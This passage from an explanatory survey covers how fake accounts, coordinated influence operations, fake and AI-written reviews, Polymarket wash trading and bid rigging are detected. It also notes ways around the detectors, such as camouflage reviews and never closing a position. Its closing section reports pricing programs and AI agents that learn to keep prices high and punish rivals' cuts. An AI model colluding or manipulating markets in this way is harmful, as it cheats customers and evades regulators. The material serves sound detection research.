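After four steps, little trust has crossed the single friendship, and every fake ranks below every genuine account. After a very long walk, trust is spread evenly over all friendships, and the fakes no longer rank below the genuine accounts.

The method provably limits the number of fake accounts that outrank genuine ones to at most the order of *g* log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts in the network and *g* is the number of friendships between genuine and fake accounts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by creating more fakes without also befriending more genuine accounts. The guarantee assumes that the genuine part of the network is well connected, so that trust spreads through it quickly, and that the attacker's friendships with real people are randomly distributed. If *g* is large, the bound is too loose to be useful.

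Real communities can be poorly connected to one another, so a genuine group far from any verified account might receive little trust. To avoid this, Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, chose verified accounts in each large community before it ran SybilRank on its 11 million users. Staff sampled the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that about 90% were fake. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake, so the ranking made much better use of reviewers' time. Higher up the list, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, which Cao and colleagues attributed to fakes that had made many real friends.

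The assumption that *g* is small fails when many genuine users befriend fakes. In a simulation with 5,000 fakes and 10,000 genuine users, 1,500 friendships between the groups reduced SybilRank's chance of ranking a random genuine user above a random fake to 70%. Hijacking accounts is an even simpler way around the defence because those accounts already have real friends. When Cao, Yang and colleagues ran SybilRank at Facebook on accounts that SynchroTrap had caught, some of the accounts ranked in the middle or near the top.

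Later methods made use of the people who accept fake friends. *Integro* predicts which users are likely to do so and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that this made precision at Tuenti up to ten times higher than with SybilRank. At Facebook, *Friend or Faux* (2020) used how people respond to friend requests from a new account. Its AUC was above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, and guessing scores 0.5. These improvements still depend on real people treating fake accounts differently from genuine ones, so a fake account that people enjoy interacting with would weaken that signal too.

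### Combining several traces

An operation may leave a strong trace in one kind of behaviour and almost none in another. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) studied genuine users and state-backed operations whose accounts had posted 49 million tweets. They built five similarity networks, each linking accounts by one behaviour: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same sequences of hashtags, writing similar text, or quickly reposting the same users. They then built a fused network, which linked two accounts if any of the five did. The table gives the share of each operation's accounts that each network captured.

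| Operation | Fast reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Similar text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

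Shared links would work well for detecting the Russian accounts but poorly for the Cuban accounts, most of which reposted the same tweets. The main reason to combine different kinds of trace is that an analyst facing a new operation does not know which kind it will leave.

Luceri and colleagues also found that the usual practice of keeping only the strongest ties worked badly. Its average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61 with thresholds from earlier studies, depending on the trace, and only between 0.52 and 0.72 with the best thresholds. They did better by keeping accounts with high eigenvector centrality, a measure of how strongly an account is tied to other well-connected accounts. This approach picks up accounts that are moderately similar to many others, which a search for near-identical pairs would miss. On the fused network, it reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.76, where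 F1 combines precision and recall and the best possible score is 1.

When the researchers trained a classifier on accounts whose status they already knew, the AUC rose to about 0.94 and the F1 score to about 0.82. In a harder test with all the countries mixed together, the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70. Its precision would be lower on a whole platform, where coordinated accounts are rarer. Coordinated accounts made up about 6% of the dataset. If the test had the same mix, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24% on a platform where one account in 1,000 is coordinated.

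A trained classifier has to recognise operations unlike those it learned from. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that performance fell when the test included new campaigns or legitimate communities. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tried a signal that does not depend on any particular tactic. They wrote each account's activity as a string of letters, such as T for a post and r for a repost, cut the string into segments and measured how much the segments differed. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, which helped a classifier to identify them. But the pattern varied between campaigns, so it may be hard to recognise in a new one.

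Detection on video platforms requires different traces because much of the content is not text. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapted the similarity-network method by comparing hashtag sequences, posting times, text and the comments that users answered with videos. It removed weak ties and poorly connected accounts, much as Luceri and colleagues had done on Twitter.

### How alike are independent users?

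Any of these scores is suspicious only if independent users would rarely reach it. Busy accounts share many items, so some of their choices will coincide by chance. Silva and colleagues estimated how often this happens using a null model, which simulates what would happen without coordination. It keeps each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but shuffles who shared what. They compared each pair's real similarity score with 100,000 simulated ones. The pair's *p*-value is the proportion of simulated scores that are at least as high as the real one, and a small value means that chance is a poor explanation.

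In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce such a score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The typical similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtags to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both pairs and many other busy accounts.

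Silva and colleagues then combined the *p*-values from reposts, hashtags and links and tested the result on nine operations. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75, but this ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. A score below 0.5 means that the method tended to rank genuine users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. These figures exclude accounts that were not active enough to test, which left only 124 of 699 accounts in one Chinese operation. The researchers also excluded any item that fewer than ten accounts had used, so the test would miss eight accounts sharing links that nobody else used, as well as Ana and Ben's rare posts.

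There is more than one reasonable way to model what uncoordinated accounts would do by chance. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four such null models for the timing of actions on 26 operations. The simplest spread each account's actions evenly over the period, so people who were awake at the same hours could look synchronised. A stricter model kept each account's daily routine. Another drew the times from everyone who had used the same item, so two strangers reposting breaking news within a minute of each other would not seem unusual. For most types of action, the choice of model changed whether an operation's signal was strong enough to detect. The strictest model is not always best, because an operation may deliberately act while an item is popular, and the model could then treat its coordination as chance.

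The same study estimated when detection is possible at all. It measured a group's signal by how far the scores of coordinated pairs exceed those of independent pairs on average, in standard deviations. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, the signal has to be at least roughly

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

Detecting a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts requires a signal of about 0.3, while detecting a group of 20 requires about 0.8. Below the required signal, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34 for any test. Even above it, some groups would take impractically long to find. Combining *M* independent traces of equal strength lowers the required signal by a factor of √*M*, so four traces halve it. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because people who repost the same tweets are also likely to share the same links and hashtags.

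Iannucci and colleagues also found that their search methods nearly always returned groups that were significantly denser than expected by chance, even when these were not the operation they were looking for. Finding a dense group is therefore weak evidence of an influence operation. Density has been more useful for detecting paid reviewers, because they have to review the same products.

Platform design can create clusters of similar behaviour. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) examined TikTok activity in Germany around the European Parliament elections and found that the kinds of similarity TikTok encourages produced the larger networks. One cluster used left-leaning music. The study concluded that much of the similarity it detected was probably organic.

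Even a perfect null model would flag activists, because activists coordinate. Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day, which independent users would rarely do. The largest group on one day was 404 accounts posting through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths and called for stricter gun laws. The algorithm correctly inferred that these accounts were not acting independently, but that did not make them fake. The researchers also found clusters of accounts on both sides in their data on the 2019 Hong Kong protests.

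Looking for automation does not separate the two cases either. In two of the three datasets where Pacheco and colleagues could check, a bot detector rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

### Labels from past takedowns

Most researchers evaluate detectors using lists of accounts that Twitter removed and publicly identified as part of information operations, along with a control group of supposedly genuine users. Twitter released more than 141 such datasets from 21 countries, but Luceri and colleagues describe its methods of identifying the accounts as opaque.

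A detector can do well on these labels by copying Twitter's detection methods. If Twitter found an operation through its shared reposts, a method based on shared reposts will probably find it again, and may miss the same operations that Twitter missed. As Silva and colleagues point out, the labels also apply only to individual accounts and do not show which ones worked together. A method could identify the right accounts but connect them incorrectly.

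Undiscovered operations can end up in the control group. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tested its method on tweets about Black Lives Matter from June 2016. It counted tweets as organic if they were still accessible in July 2023, and as coordinated if they appeared in Twitter's 2018 release on Russia's Internet Research Agency. Any other covert network whose tweets were still accessible would therefore count as organic, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

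The control users may differ from the operation in other ways. In the Chinese data that Luceri and colleagues used, operation accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets and control accounts about 46, partly because the collection stopped at 100 tweets per control user. Busy accounts look more alike by chance, so a detector could score well partly by picking out the accounts with more data. The researchers acknowledge that differences in activity between the groups could affect their results.

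Adding control users can also overturn a finding. Earlier studies had suggested that state-backed operations from different countries were coordinating. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this claim and reported that the statistical evidence for it disappeared once the analysis included organic accounts. Two governments' accounts may use the same hashtags simply because both are discussing the same war, as millions of other people are.

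Some studies do not use takedown labels and instead call the most similar accounts coordinated. Whether a study defines coordination by takedowns or by similarity can affect its conclusions about how much influence coordinated accounts have. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) compared tweets about the 2019 UK election with operations that Twitter had removed. In the UK data, accounts counted as coordinated if they had ties in the top 1% of similarity, and these accounts had little influence on how posts spread. Several of the removed operations, by contrast, were at least as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts in their networks. The UK group may have included many ordinary party supporters, and the researchers note that their data could not show whether the accounts were authentic.

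In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) describe takedown labels as incomplete and biased towards what platforms already detect. They instead planted AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data so that they would know exactly which messages a detector should find. Unlike takedown lists, such a test can measure recall. But a planted campaign uses only the tactics its designers thought of, and the messages around it may still contain real campaigns that nobody has found.

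## How are fake reviews and trades between linked accounts detected?

Fake reviews and sham trades tend to leave a more regular pattern than political posts do. A paid reviewer has to review the products whose sellers are paying, and a wash trader needs a second account that they also control to take the other side of each trade. Investigators can search a site's records for these patterns without reading any of the text.

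### Dense blocks of reviewers

Accounts cost money, so people who sell fake reviews reuse accounts for several customers. If 20 accounts all review the same 20 obscure products, those accounts and products form a dense block, a group with unusually many reviews between its accounts and products. Fraudsters have learned to hide such blocks by also reviewing popular items, according to *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018).

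FRAUDAR (Hooi et al., 2016) counters this by giving less weight to reviews of popular products. It scores a group by adding up the weights of its accounts' reviews of its products, then dividing by the total number of accounts and products in the group. A typical weight is 1/ln(*d* + 5), where *d* is the product's total number of reviews. The table compares the 20 fake accounts with 10,000 genuine customers who each reviewed 20 of the same 50 bestsellers.

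| Group | Reviews | Accounts and products | Score without weights | Score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts and obscure products | 400 | 40 | 10.0 | 3.11 |
| Genuine customers and bestsellers | 200,000 | 10,050 | 19.9 | 2.40 |

Without the weights, the honest customers look more suspicious than the fake accounts.

If each fake account also reviews 20 bestsellers as camouflage, the original block still scores 3.11. The score counts only reviews inside the block, and a review's weight depends on how popular the product is, not on how many reviews the account posts. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) states that fraudulent users cannot affect their own score by adding links to honest products. In tests by *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018), camouflage ruined the performance of an older method, CatchSync, because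 it relies on measures that change with each extra review an account posts.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with all the accounts and products and repeatedly deletes the one that contributes least to the total (*No Place to Hide*, 2018). It then returns the best-scoring group it found during this process.

This shortcut always finds a group with at least half the highest possible score. If the highest score is *g*, every member of the best group contributes at least *g*, since removing a smaller contributor would raise the average. Just before the search first deletes one of those members, that member still contributes at least *g*, and so does everyone else left, because the search always deletes the smallest contributor. Adding up all the contributions counts each review twice, once for the account and once for the product, so the remaining group's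 score at that moment is at least *g*/2.

The guarantee also means that if the best group found scores 3, no group in the data can score more than 6. But a high score doesn't prove fraud, and the guarantee alone wouldn't ensure that the search returned the right group in the example. It only requires a score of at least half of 3.11, or about 1.55, and the honest customers score more than that. The search does find the fake accounts, because every honest customer contributes less than any fake account and drops out earlier.

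FRAUDAR handles lopsided blocks badly, as *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* also found. Before weighting, its score is the number of reviews divided by the total number of accounts and products. So 20 accounts that each review the same 20 products score 10, while 400 accounts that each review the same single product score about 1, although both groups post 400 reviews. An operator with plenty of accounts could therefore get a lower score by using each account only once.

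*BadLink* (2018) found that all the methods tested had difficulty when each fake account wrote only five reviews. With 15 reviews per account and random camouflage, FRAUDAR had a precision of 0.82, and it failed when camouflage made the fake accounts about as densely connected as genuine users. Camouflage can probably raise the scores of larger groups that include real customers, although it can't lower the fake block's own score.

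### Reviews written by AI

A search for dense blocks ignores wording, so it works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the reviews. Better writing is more likely to fool detectors that analyze the text. FraudSquad, presented in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses both the text and the connections between reviews.

The researchers found no public collection of AI-written fake reviews, so they made three. They started with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022, covering 7,617 products, and chose 500 products with low ratings and few reviews. For each product, three open-weight models wrote five positive reviews based on its description and first genuine review. The researchers then added these reviews to the data as if fraudsters had hijacked existing customers' accounts. Each hijacked account posted two fake reviews, within five days of the product's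 first genuine review.

FraudSquad links two reviews if they have the same author, or if they are about the same product and either have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. A language model converts each review's text into a list of numbers, and a neural network combines these with information from linked reviews to estimate the chance that the review is fake. In the main tests, it learned from labels on only 1% of the reviews. The table also shows the highest precision and the highest recall among seven other methods, and results on two collections of fake reviews written by people.

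| Fake reviews | FraudSquad precision | FraudSquad recall | Best other precision | Best other recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Qwen2 | 92% | 99% | 48% | 56% |
| Written by Llama 3 | 91% | 98% | 78% | 81% |
| Written by a DeepSeek-trained Qwen model | 89% | 96% | 76% | 69% |
| Yelp, written by people | 34% | 38% | 22% | 25% |
| Chinese question-and-answer site, written by people | 99.9% | 88% | 70% | 61% |

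Precision on AI-written reviews was close to the maximum possible. The researchers flagged the most suspicious 3% of reviews when only 2.8% were fake, so even a perfect ranking would have reached about 93%. Precision was lower on Yelp, where the site's own filter had accepted about two thirds of the flagged reviews as normal. Some of those may be fakes that the filter missed.

FraudSquad may do worse on a live site than on the planted reviews, which all came from the same instructions and arrived soon after a product's first review. A careful fraudster could avoid both patterns. The genuine reviews came from a year when few customers used chatbots, so FraudSquad may have partly learned to tell AI writing from human writing. It might then flag an honest review that a chatbot had tidied up. Liu and colleagues do not count a review as spam just because AI wrote it, but their data contained few,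 if any, honest AI-written reviews to test whether FraudSquad makes the same distinction. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models also appear too quickly for researchers to collect training samples from all of them.

In those tests, AI wrote the text but did not run the accounts. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) considered AI agents that generate whole profiles, with coherent ratings and fluent reviews, to manipulate a site's recommendations. Its detector combined text, connections and timing. The detector's average F1 score was 0.87 across four datasets and five kinds of attack, and on one agent-based attack it beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 percentage points. The researchers added these attacks to the data themselves, so the results don't show how common such agents are on real sites.

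### Trades that go round in a loop

Wash traders want to create trading volume without taking on risk. Suppose one person owns accounts A, B and C, and A holds 100 units of a token. The table shows how each account's holding has changed since the start.

| Trade | A | B | C | Volume so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 to B | −100 | +100 | 0 | 100 |
| B sells 100 to C | −100 | 0 | +100 | 200 |
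| C sells 100 to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

If the price stays the same, each account also ends with the money it started with. Someone who saw only the volume of 300 might think the token was in demand.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) found loops of this kind on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade "Yes" and "No" shares in future events. A winning share pays one dollar. The market settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies each account, or wallet, by a code instead of a name.

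In one loop, in January 2025, three wallets traded on whether the Baltimore Ravens would win an American football championship. A wallet called srxget4 bought 63,000 "Yes" shares, while nojkfaes bought 63,000 "No" shares and then sold them to gfhdfgtyh5e. That third wallet and srxget4 then closed out their positions together. In under two minutes, the three wallets produced a trading volume of 189,000 shares and were left with none.

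*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) tests for closed loops of trades. It first finds groups of wallets in which a chain of trades leads from each wallet to every other, and keeps the groups that trade together unusually often. It then searches their trades within a fixed period for sets that change no wallet's holding by more than 1% of the average trade size.

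An outsider can accidentally break a loop of trades between wallets. On Polymarket, two wallets sold the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order came between them and left both wallets holding shares. Wash traders can also start by buying from outsiders and finish by selling to them. One group of 16 wallets bought 95 shares from the market, passed them along through 985 trades and sold them back a day later. If one person owned all the wallets, that person used less than $100 to generate a volume of more than 93,000 shares and lost about 50 cents.

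Other records can connect the wallets when the trades do not form a simple loop. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) found many more suspected wash trades in NFTs (digital collectibles) by also linking wallets through their other transfers.

### Positions that return to zero

Instead of requiring a complete loop, Sirolly and colleagues looked for wallets that habitually close their positions and trade with others that do the same. They gave each wallet a starting score, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it had closed a position at least once. A position counted as closed when it had shrunk by at least 99.5% from its peak, so keeping a few shares did not hide the pattern. They then repeatedly updated every score with the formula

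new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners),

where the average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet trades more.

The partners matter because market makers also close their positions constantly. A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time, earns the difference between the two prices and gives other people someone to trade with. Suppose market makers trade only with ordinary customers who hold their shares until the event is decided. The makers start at 1 and the customers at 0. If *m* and *c* are their final scores, then

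*m* = ½(1 + *c*) and *c* = ½(0 + *m*),

which gives *m* = 2/3 and *c* = 1/3. Wallets in a closed wash-trading ring also start at 1, but all their partners have a score of 1 too, so they stay there. The researchers flagged a trade only if both wallets scored above a threshold, which they set between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market. They chose the threshold that best separated high-scoring wallets from the rest, and flagged nothing in a market where no threshold separated them well.

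To check the results, the researchers assembled clusters of wallets that seemed to belong together because of direct payments, similar names or similar trading. They then compared the percentage of trading within each cluster that their method flagged with the percentage flagged by an adapted version of Victor and Weintraud's loop test.

| Cluster | Wallets | How the wallets traded | Loop test | Partner scores |
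|---|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | Opened and closed positions with each other | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | Formed loops of three | 72.2% | 8.7% |
| Fantasy | 514 | Mixed in real trades and left small positions open | 5.7% | 94.4% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | Traded shares priced at fractions of a cent | 0.1% | 90.9% |
| monasa | 1,816 | Central wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares | 30.0% | 0.0% |

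Partner scores mostly missed the three-wallet loops, even though these look like the easiest case to detect. Some of the loops never closed, so the wallets left holding shares started with a score of zero and lowered their partners' scores. The monasa wallet avoided detection by never closing its position, and anyone who has read the study can do the same.

Honest traders can resemble wash traders in other ways. On Intrade, an earlier prediction market, two of the largest traders closed more than half their positions within the same second, but they were profiting from price differences. Automated programs may also trade with each other without anyone planning it. In 2021, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to pay $6.5 million, partly for reporting volume that included trades between two of its own programs. The order also covered deliberate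 wash trades by a former employee.

### How much of the volume is fake?

Many cryptocurrency exchanges do not publish who traded with whom, which rules out both of these tests. Cong and colleagues (2023) instead compared trade sizes on regulated and unregulated exchanges, as Sirolly and colleagues recount. They used three tests:

- First digits. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented trade sizes may not follow it.
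- Clustering. People like round amounts, so genuine trades bunch at certain sizes. A program that picks sizes at random would not reproduce this.
- Large trades. The researchers checked whether very large trades became rarer with size at the same rate as on regulated exchanges.

They estimated from the discrepancies that wash trades averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. They suspected the exchanges of inflating their own figures to climb in rankings. However, the method cannot identify individual fake trades, and some of the discrepancy may come from differences in customers or trading rules. A program could also defeat all three tests by copying its trade sizes from a regulated exchange.

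Polymarket's public ledger allowed a more direct estimate, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sirolly and colleagues classified 24.2% of all shares traded there between November 2022 and October 2025 as likely wash trades, and flagged 14% of wallets. The weekly proportion of likely wash trades peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

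The overall figure depends on the score threshold the researchers choose. If they used one threshold for all markets, the figure would be 18.0% at a score of 0.99 and 29.2% at 0.9. The figure also counts shares instead of dollars, which gives great weight to nearly worthless shares. For example, a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win the Romanian presidency had a volume of 326.5 million shares worth only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of that volume.

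Detection methods disagree, and nobody has the ground truth to settle which is right. Fortune (2024) reports that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, concluded that about a third of trading on the 2024 US presidential market was probably wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues flagged nothing in the main Trump and Harris markets, because no threshold separated suspicious wallets from the rest well enough. TokenPost reports that Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, considers claims of manipulation exaggerated or politically driven. Forecasters care more about prices than volume, and inflated volume alone is not evidence that anyone moved prices.

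Estimates based on 2026 data are much lower, but they come from different tests. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined 600 Polymarket markets over four weeks in February and March. He flagged trades in which a wallet traded with itself or two wallets reversed their roles within about four minutes. The median share per market was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. He calls this a lower bound because the test misses larger groups. In the older Polymarket data, a similar test of pairs with a three-minute limit flagged only 7.5% of volume, while partner scores flagged 24.2%.

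Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, searched for loops of up to five steps in trades up to April 2026. The median market had no flagged volume in any category. Polymarket phased in trading fees from January, which made it more expensive to trade with oneself, and the flagged share then fell, but only by about 0.04 percentage points. Qin and Yang had not checked the loop test against confirmed cases. Polymarket's own routing addresses distorted the data much more, though not through fraud. They accounted for more than half of the $60.9 billion in nominal volume, and removing them left $28.6 billion.

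*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) used a simpler filter, which flagged wallets that did most of their trading with very few partners. It flagged 17.7% of 2.48 million wallets, but these accounted for only 3.9% of the money buyers paid. The study applied the filter to all buyers, while earlier work had required at least 100 trades. Many of the flagged wallets may therefore be innocent, because a newcomer with a single purchase has done all their trading with one partner, as a wash trader might.

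The 2026 figures are consistent with a real decline in wash trading since late 2024, but wash traders may also have moved to patterns that these tests miss. Either way, more money is now at stake, as Polymarket and Kalshi together reached nearly $24 billion in monthly trading by April 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Counting suspicious cases without a second check can also inflate an estimate. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) applied three stricter tests to the cases it had initially flagged among meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. It found strong evidence in 1,014 of the flagged cases, or 31%.

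### Claiming a giveaway many times

A likely motive for wash trading on Polymarket is an airdrop, a giveaway of new tokens to people who have used a service. More active users often receive more tokens, and many sell them immediately. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would hold an airdrop. According to Crypto News Australia's *Study Finds One-Quarter of Polymarket Trading May Be Artificial*, the researchers thought the confirmation might explain that month's surge in wash trading.

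An airdrop is vulnerable to a Sybil attack if each wallet can claim separately. Polymarket did not check users' identities during the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied, so one person could open thousands of wallets. The largest cluster they identified had 109,142 wallets, which lost about $64,000, or 59 cents each. If a giveaway paid each wallet a dollar, the owner would profit, before labour and other costs. Paying strictly in proportion to volume would remove the advantage of using many wallets, but would still reward wash trades. A project could also require proof that each claimant is a different person.

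Heavy trading with almost no profit or loss can be a sign that linked accounts are trading with each other, since real traders try to make money and sometimes lose it. One suspicious wallet traded more than a million shares in 33 markets and finished with a profit of exactly zero. A network of 1,028 wallets traded $407 million worth of shares and lost only $511. Investigators could trace the network's money to a wallet called fengchu, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six other wallets within four hours.

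Wallets created for a giveaway often appear in bursts. The monasa wallet traded with 1,811 others, all created within 18 minutes of each other. Tens of thousands of other wallets had names made of a first name and a few random characters, such as "Veronica2nge". None of this shows that AI agents were involved, since an ordinary script could have created the wallets and made the trades.

Someone who controls many wallets can build up their trading histories by trading with other people. In one Polymarket market, 3,866 wallets bought shares from 12 apparently genuine market makers at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5 cents, so each wallet gained a trading history for a tiny loss. Tests for wash trading generally miss this activity, even if one person controls all 3,866 wallets, because the market makers were probably doing normal business.

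## Can prices and bids reveal collusion between AI agents?

Wash traders and fake reviewers leave links between accounts because one party controls them all. But if rival firms each have their own AI agent setting prices, a supervisor will find separate devices, bank accounts and owners, whether or not the agents are keeping prices high together. The supervisor therefore has to judge from what each firm charged, who bid and who won.

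### Agreements and parallel pricing

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and both charge drivers €2 a litre. If the owners met and agreed on that price, they are colluding explicitly. If they never spoke, but each keeps charging €2 because the other would match any cut within the hour, they are colluding tacitly.

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors but allows parallel pricing, in which firms match each other's prices without agreeing to do so. Investigators can prove an agreement with emails, meetings or side payments, and firms know how to avoid making one. A ban on parallel pricing would be hard to obey, because a gas station that competes honestly also watches the prices at the station across the road.

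This distinction is harder to apply to AI agents. If two agents settle a price by exchanging messages, they have reached something like an agreement, but no person took part in it. If they only watch each other's prices, there are no messages to find. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeats an earlier warning that authorities may struggle to prosecute such cases, since the firms may not know what strategy their agents are following.

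Economists do not consider high prices alone to be collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, explain that a cartel lasts only if its members make cheating unprofitable by punishing anyone who does it. Without the threat of punishment, a high price must have some other cause, such as an agent that has misjudged its customers.

### Screening a tender

In a procurement tender, firms submit sealed bids and the lowest one wins. Members of a cartel choose the winner in advance, and the others may submit "phantom" bids that are too high to win but make the tender look competitive. Collusion screens check the bids for signs of this. The table compares two invented tenders, with bids in thousands of euros.

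| | Road tender | Bridge tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 108, 117, 125 | 100, 103, 104, 105 |
| Average bid | 112.5 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Gap between winner and runner-up | 8 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of losing bids | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap divided by that standard deviation | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Competing firms usually have different costs and make different guesses about their rivals, so their bids spread out. Cartel members may instead place their phantom bids a little above the agreed winner's, as the bridge bidders could have done. The losing bids are then closer to one another than to the winning bid.

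*Missing Bids* documents a similar gap in Japanese procurement auctions, where very few losing bids fell just above the winning one. This is odd under competition, because the winner could regularly have asked for slightly more and still won the contract. A cartel, however, may want to keep the other bids well above its chosen winner's so that no other member wins by mistake.

The bids on the bridge tender could also have an innocent explanation. The three losers may buy steel from the same supplier, while the winner has a depot next to the site. They may all have started from the same published cost estimate, or used the same software to prepare their bids. Four bids could also form this pattern by chance, so a supervisor would want to know whether the same firms repeat it over many tenders and take turns to win. The road bidders could still be colluding, because a cartel can spread out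 its phantom bids.

### Taking costs into account

*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) proposes two tests that rule out some of these innocent explanations. The first is conditional independence, which means that firms' bids should be unrelated after accounting for everything they publicly know about one another's costs. The second is exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid should depend only on costs, not on who its rivals are. If a firm lowers its bid when a rival has a depot near the site, it should do so for any rival with a depot equally near. A firm that competes hard against every company except one would fail the second test.

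They applied the tests to contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid, as a proportion of the engineer's cost estimate, from the firm's distance to the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and spare capacity. The part of the bid that this prediction doesn't explain is the residual. If *r* is the correlation between two firms' residuals over *n* shared tenders, and the bids are independent, then

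*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) × √(*n* − 3)

should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

The largest firm and one of its rivals had bid against each other 67 times, with a correlation of −0.52, which gives *z* = −0.583 × 8 = −4.66. When one of them bid unusually high, the other tended to bid unusually low, as they might if they were taking turns to lose. Bajari and Ye tested 23 pairs, and four failed, when chance alone would produce about one failure. But the other three pairs that failed had rarely bid against each other. The largest firm also failed the exchangeability test with a different rival, and the owners of both those firms had been punished for bid rigging in the 1980s.

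Even so, Bajari and Ye did not conclude that these firms were colluding again. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were normal, and found that collusion would imply margins much higher than the veterans thought plausible, which made competition the far more probable explanation. An earlier version of the analysis had produced many more failures because it ignored firms' familiarity with state regulations, an omission that contractors pointed out. A supervisor who trusted that version would have suspected honest firms.

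A cartel can also pass both tests. If every firm multiplies its competitive bid by 1.1, the bids still follow costs and are as independent as before, but the customer pays 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no cartel that had done this deliberately. AI agents might do something like it by accident, since in most experiments they just charge more and don't need phantom bids.

### Programs that learned to charge more

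The best-known early experiment, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used a simple technique called Q-learning. Each of two programs kept a table of the estimated profit from every possible price, given the prices in the previous period. It tried prices at random, updated the table with the results and gradually settled on the prices that had worked best. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish each other for price cuts.

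Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and found that prices settled 73% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the price a single owner of both firms would choose. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money overall.

Bajari and Ye's tests could not have been used here, because costs in the simulation never changed. A supervisor could have noticed the high prices only by comparing them with costs, or with prices from before the programs arrived. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes research that found signs of a similar effect at German petrol stations, whose margins rose over a couple of years as algorithmic pricing spread. That timing is consistent with programs slowly learning to collude, though higher margins do not show how the programs would respond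 to a price cut.

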